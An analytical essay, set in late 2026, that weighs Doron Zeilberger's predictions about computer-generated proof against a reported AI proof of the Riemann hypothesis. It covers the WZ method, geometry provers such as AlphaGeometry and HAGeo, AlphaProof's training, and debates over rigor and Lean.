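Almost nobody expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and around 2035 just before the announcement. Claude's own estimate of the chance of a proof within a 40-day window was 0.05%. Zeilberger did better, though he was expressing a hope rather than making a prediction. In 2020 he wanted a computer-assisted proof within ten to twenty years, and it came in six.

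| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is "quite likely" trivial (1993) | 2193 | Proved 167 years ahead of the date, but not yet routine |
| A paper puts a price on Goldbach's conjecture (1993) | about 2100 | Open |
| Computers no longer need mathematicians (1999) | about 2049 | Open |
| A reasonable chance of proofs of Riemann and Goldbach (2009) | "in our lifetime" | Riemann proved; Goldbach open |
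| Wiles's proof of Fermat is utterly trivial (2009) | by 2059 | Open |
| Humans still write the programs (2009) | until 2059 | Already doubtful |
| Computers completely surpass humans (2009) | by 2209 | Open, and likely to come early |
| Computers easily do most of what humans do (2013) | 2033 to 2043 | Early for proving theorems; open for the rest |
| Machines manage without humans (2016, 2017, 2020) | 2066 to 2070 | Open |
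| Humans do mathematics only for fun (2026) | "very soon" | Not yet true, and too vague to date |

In his 2009 forecast about the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture, Zeilberger assumed the usual level of rigor or less. The Riemann proof was far more rigorous, so he was right about the chance of a proof but underestimated its rigor.

His expectation that humans would keep writing the programs until 2059 has held up worst. The Riemann archive averages nearly 380,000 lines of code a day over the 45 days from October 6 to November 20, more than any team of people could have typed. Zeilberger could reply that he meant the programs that find proofs, and that people still design and train the models. That defense is reasonable for now, but it leaves human programmers a much smaller job than he described.

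Several later forecasts cannot be scored. No event would settle whether most papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* are "obsolete", or whether the case for conceptual mathematics looks "laughable", because both depend on who is judging. The 2013 forecast is far more useful because it has a date within most readers' lifetimes and covers most of what mathematicians do. Its outcome will therefore depend heavily on how well machines can explain proofs and build theories. If they can do both before 2033, Zeilberger will have been too cautious.

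## Do the new systems work the way he expected?

Zeilberger expected mathematicians to write what they know in Maple or a successor, which would turn whole areas of mathematics into routine calculation. AI has mostly developed differently. The systems behind the theorems of 2026 learned from human writing and from practice. His approach has come closest to matching these systems in plane geometry.

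In March 1999 he looked forward to ever higher-level programming languages, from machine code through C to Maple and beyond, which would make the transcription easier. He believed that computers would eventually prove everything from scratch, but he wanted to give them a head start so that people of his generation could see the results. The WZ method had already made one area routine in this way.

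### A WZ proof in full

The entries in each row of Pascal's triangle add up to a power of 2. For example, 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 = 2³. Write C(n, k) for the entry in position k of row n, counting both from 0, and let C(n, k) be 0 outside the row. The claim is that the entries of row n add up to 2ⁿ. Dividing by 2ⁿ, a trick that Zeilberger credits to Wilf, turns the target into 1. So define

F(n, k) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

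and prove that F(n, k), summed over k, equals 1 for every n. The certificate is a single fraction:

R(n, k) = −k / (2(n + 1 − k)).

Multiplying F by R gives a second function, G, which simplifies to

G(n, k) = −C(n, k − 1) / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

The simplified form also covers k = n + 1, where the denominator of R is zero. The proof rests on one equation:

F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).

To check it, recall that each entry in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, so C(n + 1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k − 1). The left side is therefore

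[C(n, k) + C(n, k − 1) − 2C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ⁺¹ = [C(n, k − 1) − C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

and substituting the formula for G into the right side gives the same thing.

Adding up the equation for k = 0, 1, …, n + 1 cancels every value of G on the right except the first and last, leaving G(n, n + 2) − G(n, 0). Both of these are 0, so the sum of F is the same for n + 1 as for n. For n = 0 the sum is C(0, 0)/2⁰ = 1, so it is 1 for every n, which proves the claim.

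A computer finds R by routine algebra, even though this looks like the clever part. The program works out the denominator and a limit on the degree of the numerator, writes the numerator with unknown coefficients, and solves a system of linear equations to find them.

The method covers sums of hypergeometric terms. A term F(n, k) is hypergeometric if raising n or k by 1 multiplies it by a ratio of polynomials. Here the ratios are (n + 1)/(2(n + 1 − k)) and (n − k)/(k + 1). Wilf and Zeilberger proved that, under a further technical condition, such a sum satisfies a recurrence, a rule that links each value to earlier ones, and that a computer can find this recurrence. To prove two sums equal, the computer checks that both satisfy the same recurrence and start with the same values. The method proves Dixon's identity, and a variant proves many identities from number theory. Zeilberger acknowledged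 that some artificial examples would still take too much time and memory.

He also speculated that similar methods would "trivialize" large parts of mathematics. The WZ method reduces every question in its class to whether two polynomials are equal, which a computer can always decide, but most mathematics has no known reduction of that kind. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Terence Tao, explains that decision procedures are powerful within restricted languages but do not extend to logic in general, where a search for a proof may run forever if the statement is not valid. Writing a theorem as an equation is not enough. Zeilberger's 1993 list gives the Riemann hypothesis as the equation Re(s) = ½, but the WZ method does not apply because the hypothesis is not a claim about a hypergeometric sum.

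### Plane geometry, the closest test

René Descartes's coordinates provided a general way to reduce geometry to algebra. Zeilberger named a Maple package after him, *RENE.txt* (Zeilberger, 1998). According to its header, the package gives proofs of 55 theorems in plane geometry.

The theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at a point shows how this works, because proving it takes no geometric insight once the corners have coordinates. The corners can be placed at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (a, b). The altitude from the third corner is then x = a, and the altitude from the first is (a − 1)x + by = 0, so they cross where y = a(1 − a)/b. The altitude from the second corner is a(x − 1) + by = 0. Substituting the crossing point into the left side gives a(a − 1) + a(1 − a), which is 0, so this altitude passes through the same point.

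In RENE a theorem is a short program that carries out such a calculation. Zeilberger wrote in *Foreword to Shalosh B. Ekhad XIV's Geometry Textbook* that "THE STATEMENT IS THE PROOF", because Maple runs the statement and answers "true" or "false". The package includes four Olympiad problems from 1978 to 1982. But the algebra can get too big for Maple, as it did for one theorem of Miquel's. In that case Zeilberger had the program try random whole numbers instead and label the result an empirical proof.

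Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün developed in the 1970s, is a more systematic version of the same approach. It turns the assumptions and conclusion into polynomial equations, then eliminates variables to test whether the conclusion follows. It also identifies which degenerate cases to exclude, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a neural language model. The engine starts from the given facts and applies geometric rules and algebra on angles, ratios and distances until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, the language model proposes an auxiliary construction, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine runs again with the extra point. In a triangle with two equal sides, adding the midpoint of the third side lets the engine prove that the angles opposite the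 equal sides are equal.

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the language model on 100 million synthetic theorems and proofs. They generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Zeilberger had imagined something similar in *Introduction to Shalosh B. Ekhad XIV's Geometry Textbook (ca. 2050)*, where a program starts with three points, keeps constructing new objects, and records a theorem whenever a new object coincides with an old one. He did not foresee that a neural network would then learn from the results.

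AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, while its engine alone solved 14. Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10. Three months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues ran Wu's method again and solved 15 (*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, 2024), even though they could not translate four of the problems into their software. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. AlphaGeometry had missed two of the 15, so the two methods together solved 27.

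Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that a successor with a stronger language model and a much faster engine solved all 30. They also introduced a fuller test of 50 problems, covering all Olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of them. In December 2025, *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* reported that InternGeometry, a language-model agent that learned from only 13,000 examples, solved 44 of the 50.

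The best evidence for Zeilberger's side came out the same month. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) removed the neural network. Adding auxiliary points at random was enough to solve 25 of the 30 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, which favors points with a special position, such as one where three lines meet, solved 28. They also reported that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong.

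| System | Method | Out of 30 | Out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, reported by Trinh and colleagues | Symbolic | 10 | – |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | Symbolic | 14 | 14 |
| Wu's method, rerun by Sinha and colleagues | Symbolic | 15 | – |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | Symbolic | 21 | – |
| AlphaGeometry | Neural and symbolic | 25 | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Neural and symbolic | 27 | – |
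| AlphaGeometry2 | Neural and symbolic | 30 | 42 |
| Random points, tested by Duan and colleagues | Symbolic | 25 | – |
| HAGeo | Symbolic | 28 | – |
| InternGeometry | Neural and symbolic | – | 44 |
| Average human gold medalist | – | 25.9 | 40.9 |

The comparison is imperfect because HAGeo's engine runs about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and handles cases the older engine could not. Still, most of these problems turned out not to need a neural network, and Zeilberger's view of plane geometry as routine looks sound. The 2024 scores are out of date as a measure of AI, but they matter here because geometry is one of the few areas where both approaches have attempted the same problems.

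### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof handles other kinds of Olympiad problem, which have no equivalent of Descartes's coordinates. It writes its proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how Hubert, Mehta and colleagues built it.

AlphaProof's developers first trained a neural network on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib. They needed far more problems than people had formalized, so they used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful for practice, since it gave AlphaProof a precise statement to prove or disprove.

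AlphaProof then practiced on these statements. At each point in a proof, the network suggests several next steps and estimates how much work remains. For example, a useful step in proving that there are infinitely many primes is to introduce the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean carries out each suggestion and shows what is left to prove, and a search program explores the most promising branches. When Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, the network trains on it, which improves its later suggestions. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem and practices on them before returning to the original.

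AlphaProof took two to three days to solve each of three problems from the 2024 Olympiad, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics, Zeilberger's field. On past Olympiads, too, AlphaProof solved only about 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

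### Language models with tools

AlphaProof had to express every step in Lean, but a current language model can reason in ordinary prose, try an idea, and change course when it finds a problem. It can also use other software when that helps. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, Carbone (2025) describes how a model does calculations. It writes a short program that uses a library for exact algebra, such as SymPy, then runs the program and continues its reasoning with the result. The library is reliable, but the model may use it to solve the wrong problem. Carbone also doubted that language models could truly reason, but the theorems of 2026 have made that judgment out of date.

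With Lean, the model writes a formal proof and uses the error messages to revise it until Lean accepts it. But Lean is optional. According to Carbone, the Google DeepMind model that reached gold-medal level in 2025 used no separate proof assistant.

In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) gave 15 AI systems 133 research-level problems, with and without access to SageMath, a free computer algebra system. Access raised the share of problems solved by 9.7 percentage points on average. The best performer, GPT-5.5, solved 67.7% of the problems without SageMath and 75.2% with it. The test favored computer algebra because Snopov and Magai had selected problems that suited it.

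### Taught, but not by transcription

Zeilberger was mostly wrong about the method. Language models supplied many of the ideas that people had lacked for the 2026 theorems, and nobody had programmed those ideas into Maple. Symbolic tools are still important for calculating and checking, and in geometry they can do nearly all the work. Elsewhere, they mostly support a system that learned its mathematics in another way.

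Part of his transcription plan came true, though in a language he did not favor. Mathlib is a large body of mathematics that people have written out for a computer, much as he urged in 1999. AlphaProof learned from Mathlib's proofs and can use its theorems. But people did not have to transcribe everything, because a language model produced the 80 million statements AlphaProof practiced on.

One of Zeilberger's remarks from 2009 has held up better than his plan. In *On Human Supremacy and Why We Should Abandon It*, Zeilberger (2009) responded to the argument that a computer might check Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem but could never have found it. He said that Wiles used heuristics, which he called "quasi-algorithms", and that computers would soon learn these tricks and use them much better than humans. That is a fair description of what neural networks have since done, which is to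 pick up problem-solving habits that mathematicians use but would struggle to write down as exact rules.

He probably did not have neural networks in mind, though. In the same essay, his example of teaching a computer was a former student's work on programming computers to reason symbolically about chess on a board of any size.

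## Has rigorous proof lost its place, as he said it would?

So far the opposite has happened. Zeilberger expected near certainty to become so much cheaper than proof that mathematicians would stop paying for proof. Instead, machines have made formal proof, the strictest kind, much cheaper, and mathematicians now worry that they cannot understand the proofs machines give them.

### Near certainty at a discount

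The forecast grew out of the linear equations that a computer solves to find a WZ certificate. The identity must hold for every n, so n appears in the coefficients, which can make the calculation enormous. Replacing n with a particular number, say 17, makes it much faster. Such a system usually has more equations than unknowns, so a random one would almost never have a solution. Zeilberger concluded that if the equations can be solved for several values of n, the identity is almost certainly true.

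Accepting a small chance of error can save a lot of work when checking whether two polynomials are the same. Two different polynomials of degree at most 100 can agree at no more than 100 values of x. If someone picks x at random from the first million whole numbers, the chance that they agree there is at most 1 in 10,000. With three independent picks, the chance that they agree every time is at most one in a trillion. A complete proof requires checking 101 different values, which is 98 more tests.

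Zeilberger thought the extra tests were a waste of money unless the identity was known to imply something like the Riemann hypothesis. He predicted that mathematicians would instead publish the result with the price of a full proof. If statement A cost p to prove fully and statement B cost q, anything deduced from both would cost p + q. Eventually, he thought, they would stop tracking prices, and colleagues who still insisted on rigor would look like a fringe sect of harmless eccentrics.

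Zeilberger's imaginary paper on Goldbach's conjecture gave a probability above 0.99999, but even small doubts accumulate in a long proof. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If each were only 99.999% certain, and errors were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 1 in 3,600. Long proofs therefore need much better odds for each step. The polynomial test can supply them because a false polynomial identity fails almost everywhere, so a few random tries will expose it. Goldbach's conjecture has no such test, and a single even number could be the only counterexample. Zeilberger's abstract promised a probability "in a certain precise sense" but did not define that sense.

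Mathematicians have long worked with unproved statements, though. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Bernhard Riemann, who in 1859 called his hypothesis very probable and put aside the search for a proof because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. Later mathematicians published many theorems that begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", but they never stopped wanting the proof. These theorems are the closest thing in ordinary mathematics to priced theorems, since the reader can see what remains unproved.

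### What his critics asked for

*The Mathematical Intelligencer* reprinted Zeilberger's essay in 1994 with a reply by George Andrews, who also worked on identities and called the WZ method a godsend. Andrews saw "not one scintilla of evidence" in it for a turn away from rigor. He wanted evidence in the form of identities that Zeilberger's computer had discovered, that mattered to mathematics beyond the search for identities, and that were too complicated for the algorithm to prove.

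Zeilberger later tried semi-rigorous proof on one of Andrews's own conjectures. The q-TSPP conjecture, which Andrews and David Robbins had proposed, gives a formula for counting highly symmetrical stacks of cubes. Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger (2011), in *A Proof Of George Andrews' and David Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture*, recalled that their semi-rigorous proof "failed to impress anyone", so they produced a rigorous one. The case did not meet Andrews's conditions, because people had found the conjecture and a full proof turned out to be feasible. In the title of *Opinion 121* (2012), Zeilberger also complained that three journals had rejected a "non-rigorous" but "absolutely certain" disproof of a 45-year-old conjecture.

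Mathematicians could have settled for near certainty about the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. After years of work on Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof, the referees said they were 99% sure it was correct (De Toffoli 2024, *Proofs for a Price*). The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof, but Hales then led a project to check all of it formally, which took him and 21 other people eleven years. Zeilberger had advised him in 2009 to drop the project and work on open problems.

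De Toffoli argues that ordinary proofs are less certain than Zeilberger assumed. The Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky found a serious error in one of his own results more than ten years after publishing it, and Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four color theorem stood for eleven years. She reasons that if people cannot be sure of their proofs, computers might lead them to be more rigorous. In her rewrite of Zeilberger's abstract, set in about 2050, mathematicians have an ordinary proof of Goldbach's conjecture, have checked it thoroughly, and could formalize it for $1 million.

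Zeilberger conceded "tomorrow" to her but not "the day after tomorrow". That phrase has no date, though his 2015 forecast runs only to 2065.

De Toffoli was right about the direction, but she expected a readable proof first and a formal one later, if anyone would pay for it. With the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first, and people are still trying to write the readable one. She had already objected to such a case in 2024, when she imagined an extraterrestrial who could follow a valid argument far too long for any human. She denied that such an argument would be a proof, because nobody could share it. She and Duede now apply much the same standard to the Riemann proof. They say a proof should, in principle, let mathematicians check a claim without trusting anyone else.

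### Is everything that anyone proves trivial?

Zeilberger also has an argument that does not depend on prices. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. Some short statements have only enormously long proofs.
2. Anything that a person or a computer proves has a proof of manageable length.
3. The length of a statement's shortest proof measures its depth.

It follows that everything anyone proves is trivial.

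The first premise is true. If a computer could calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof could be, it could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Logicians have shown that no program can decide this for ordinary mathematics, so no computer can calculate such a limit.

In *Opinion 189*, Zeilberger made the stronger claim that "most" short statements have very long proofs, and credited it to Kurt Gödel. When a reader asked for a reference, he could not supply one. Months later the reader passed on an example from the logician Matthias Baaz, the statement that no proof of length n ends in a contradiction. Logicians built that statement to be about proofs, so it gives no reason to think that Goldbach's conjecture, or any other question that mathematicians ask for its own sake, needs a very long proof.

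Zeilberger answered this in *Opinion 66* (2005), arguing that people pick problems they can do and look down on the rest. He is partly right, because solved problems are a biased sample. But mathematicians did not pick the Riemann hypothesis for being easy, since they failed to prove it for 167 years, and it still had a proof that a machine could find.

The third premise is the weakest. Proof length depends on the axioms, and Zeilberger noted in 1993 that adding an axiom can shorten proofs. A statement could therefore be deep in one system and shallow in another. No one knows the length of the shortest proof of most theorems, and a known proof can be much longer than necessary. The known Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, shrank by more than 99% in five days.

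*Opinion 66* has a simpler definition, which began as a joke at the expense of Jean Dieudonné, a member of Bourbaki, the group of French mathematicians who published under one name. Dieudonné had dismissed some unsolved problems as "stillborn". Zeilberger adapted this attitude by proposing to call a problem trivial if a human could solve it, semi-trivial if only a computer could, and non-trivial if neither could. On that definition, the Riemann hypothesis would no longer count as deep if Claude proved it. Since no proof could contradict the thesis, it cannot predict what mathematicians will prove.

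The theorems of 2026 do not rule out a more modest claim, that some statements worth knowing have no proof that any machine could ever write down. Evidence would then be all that anyone could get for those statements.

### What he has said about Lean and AI

In January 2009, after the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* devoted an issue to formal proof, Zeilberger called formal proof a waste of computers' time and, even more regrettably, of people's. He granted that it was useful for checking software and that formal proofs of a few theorems were nice to have, but he expected diminishing returns to set in very soon.

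Arthan, in *Feedback to Opinion 94*, disagreed. He explained that a well-designed proof assistant relies on a small core program to check each inference, so only a bug in that core can let a false proof through. Systems like Maple, he said, give no indication of how reliable their answers are. He correctly predicted "continued and accelerating progress" in formal proof.

By 2022 Lean had become much more popular, and Zeilberger called using it in research a step in the wrong direction. He compared formalizing known proofs to Pig Latin, which he said stops being fun after a couple of times. He was more alarmed to hear that colleagues were teaching undergraduates with Lean.

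In 2024 Zeilberger attacked mathematicians who had written about computers and proof for a special issue of the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*. It annoyed him that none of them had cited him. He retold Richard Feynman's story of young rabbis who asked whether electricity was fire. They cared only about whether they could use electricity on the Sabbath, not about the physics. Zeilberger thought mathematicians were treating computers the same way, as a new means of serving an old religion.

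*Opinion 196*, from June 2026, responds to the recent progress in AI. Zeilberger accepts that computers are becoming much smarter than people and will do all the non-trivial mathematics. He regrets that people use Lean and Coq to continue the old "lemma-theorem-corollary agenda", and language models to produce human-like theorems. He hopes that computers will refuse to waste their time on statements that interest humans.

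Zeilberger has no known comments on AI after *Opinion 196*, and none that name AlphaProof or AlphaGeometry. He wrote that opinion five months before the Riemann proof, so his view of the proof is unknown.

Zeilberger hopes that machines will give up rigor, but for now the way people train them favors it. AlphaProof learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that heuristics, motivation and experimental evidence are harder to check automatically, and therefore harder to train on.

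### Tao's case for Lean

Terence Tao wants to use Lean for new work as well as existing work. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), he said on a panel in 2014 that mathematicians might one day collaborate in groups of hundreds and let computers check the results, but the other panelists were incredulous.

Tao (2024), in *Machine assisted proof*, explained why checking makes this possible. Co-authors normally have to trust and verify one another's work, so groups rarely grow beyond about five people. With a proof assistant, the organizers can split a proof into precisely stated pieces and hand them to strangers, because the software checks each piece separately. Tao led about 20 people who formalized a 33-page proof this way in three weeks. The same checking makes unreliable AI useful, because a language model may produce plausible nonsense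 but the proof assistant will reject it.

Zeilberger's Pig Latin complaint does not account for this use of Lean, but he predicted better than Tao what computers would be able to do. In 2024 Tao expected AI to become "a valuable assistant" in the near future and treated an autonomous problem-solver as science fiction. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao still thought deep conjectures were out of reach for a fully autonomous AI.

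They also acknowledged that formal checking doesn't catch mistakes in how a theorem is stated. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If a careless formal version allowed zero, the software would certify 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ as a disproof. They also worried about "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader very little.

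By September this had become Tao's main concern. He and 24 other Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major open problems but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, they see solving problems as a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for it. A solution used to mean that someone had found a new idea, which other mathematicians could then simplify until it reached the textbooks. They warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

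The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) included a dissenting reply from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who argued that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has always changed and will change again. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers published his reasons for not signing.

In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao asked mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and finding the right proof. Zeilberger also dislikes the race for prestige. Both men expect computers to take over much of the work of proving, and both would like more experiment and heuristic reasoning. In 1993 Zeilberger compared the computer to the telescope. Cutts (2026) uses the same image in *AI is turning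 math into a science*, saying that mathematicians have until now been both telescope and astronomer.

Zeilberger thinks mathematicians will need looser reasoning because full proof will be too expensive, whereas Klowden and Tao think they can safely use it because trustworthy proof will be automatic.

### The price of certainty

Zeilberger wrote in 1993 that absolute truth would become "more and more expensive". The reported estimates of effort mostly suggest the opposite. In 2024 Tao estimated that a correct formal proof was about 20 times as hard to write as an informal one, and saw no fundamental obstacle to bringing the ratio below one. Klowden and Tao put it at five to ten times as long. These are rough estimates of slightly different things, but a downward trend is plausible.

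Finding proofs has become cheaper too. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites long-open problems that OpenAI solved in August for a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. That figure excludes the cost of training the model, but it is far below the $10 billion that Zeilberger imagined for Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody can compare the two directly until someone proves the conjecture.

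Proofs increasingly come with formal verification, and Goldberg asks for both in one prompt. Claude's August result raised the lower bound on the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic reported that it came with a formally verifiable proof.

The effort has shifted to understanding proofs. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?*, reports that AI-written proofs have left mathematicians with a lot of extra work. Neither Zeilberger's price tags nor De Toffoli's included that work.

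### "Only this way"

Zeilberger was wrong when he said in 2009 that only the usual rigor, or less, offered a reasonable chance of seeing the Riemann hypothesis proved in our lifetime. The proof came less than eighteen years later, in the most rigorous form available. Its rigor also made it believable. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes a description of Alpöge's attempt at a readable version as an "unreadable travesty of slop", and no team of referees could have vouched for it. Zeilberger could point out that the other problems he named in 2009 are still open, but relaxed standards have not settled those either.

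His forecast about proof has therefore failed so far. The version that runs to 2065 could still come true, but it looks weak because he assumed that certainty would keep getting more expensive.

AI might yet revive, in a different way, Zeilberger's idea of giving unproved statements a probability of being true. Klowden and Tao note that AI is getting better at guessing the answers to very hard questions without anything like a proof, and they want standard procedures for citing such guesses. Suppose a system kept a public record of its guesses, and later proofs confirmed 999 out of every 1,000. That record could be used to estimate the probability that its guess about Goldbach's conjecture was right, but only if the conjecture resembled the questions that proofs had already settled.
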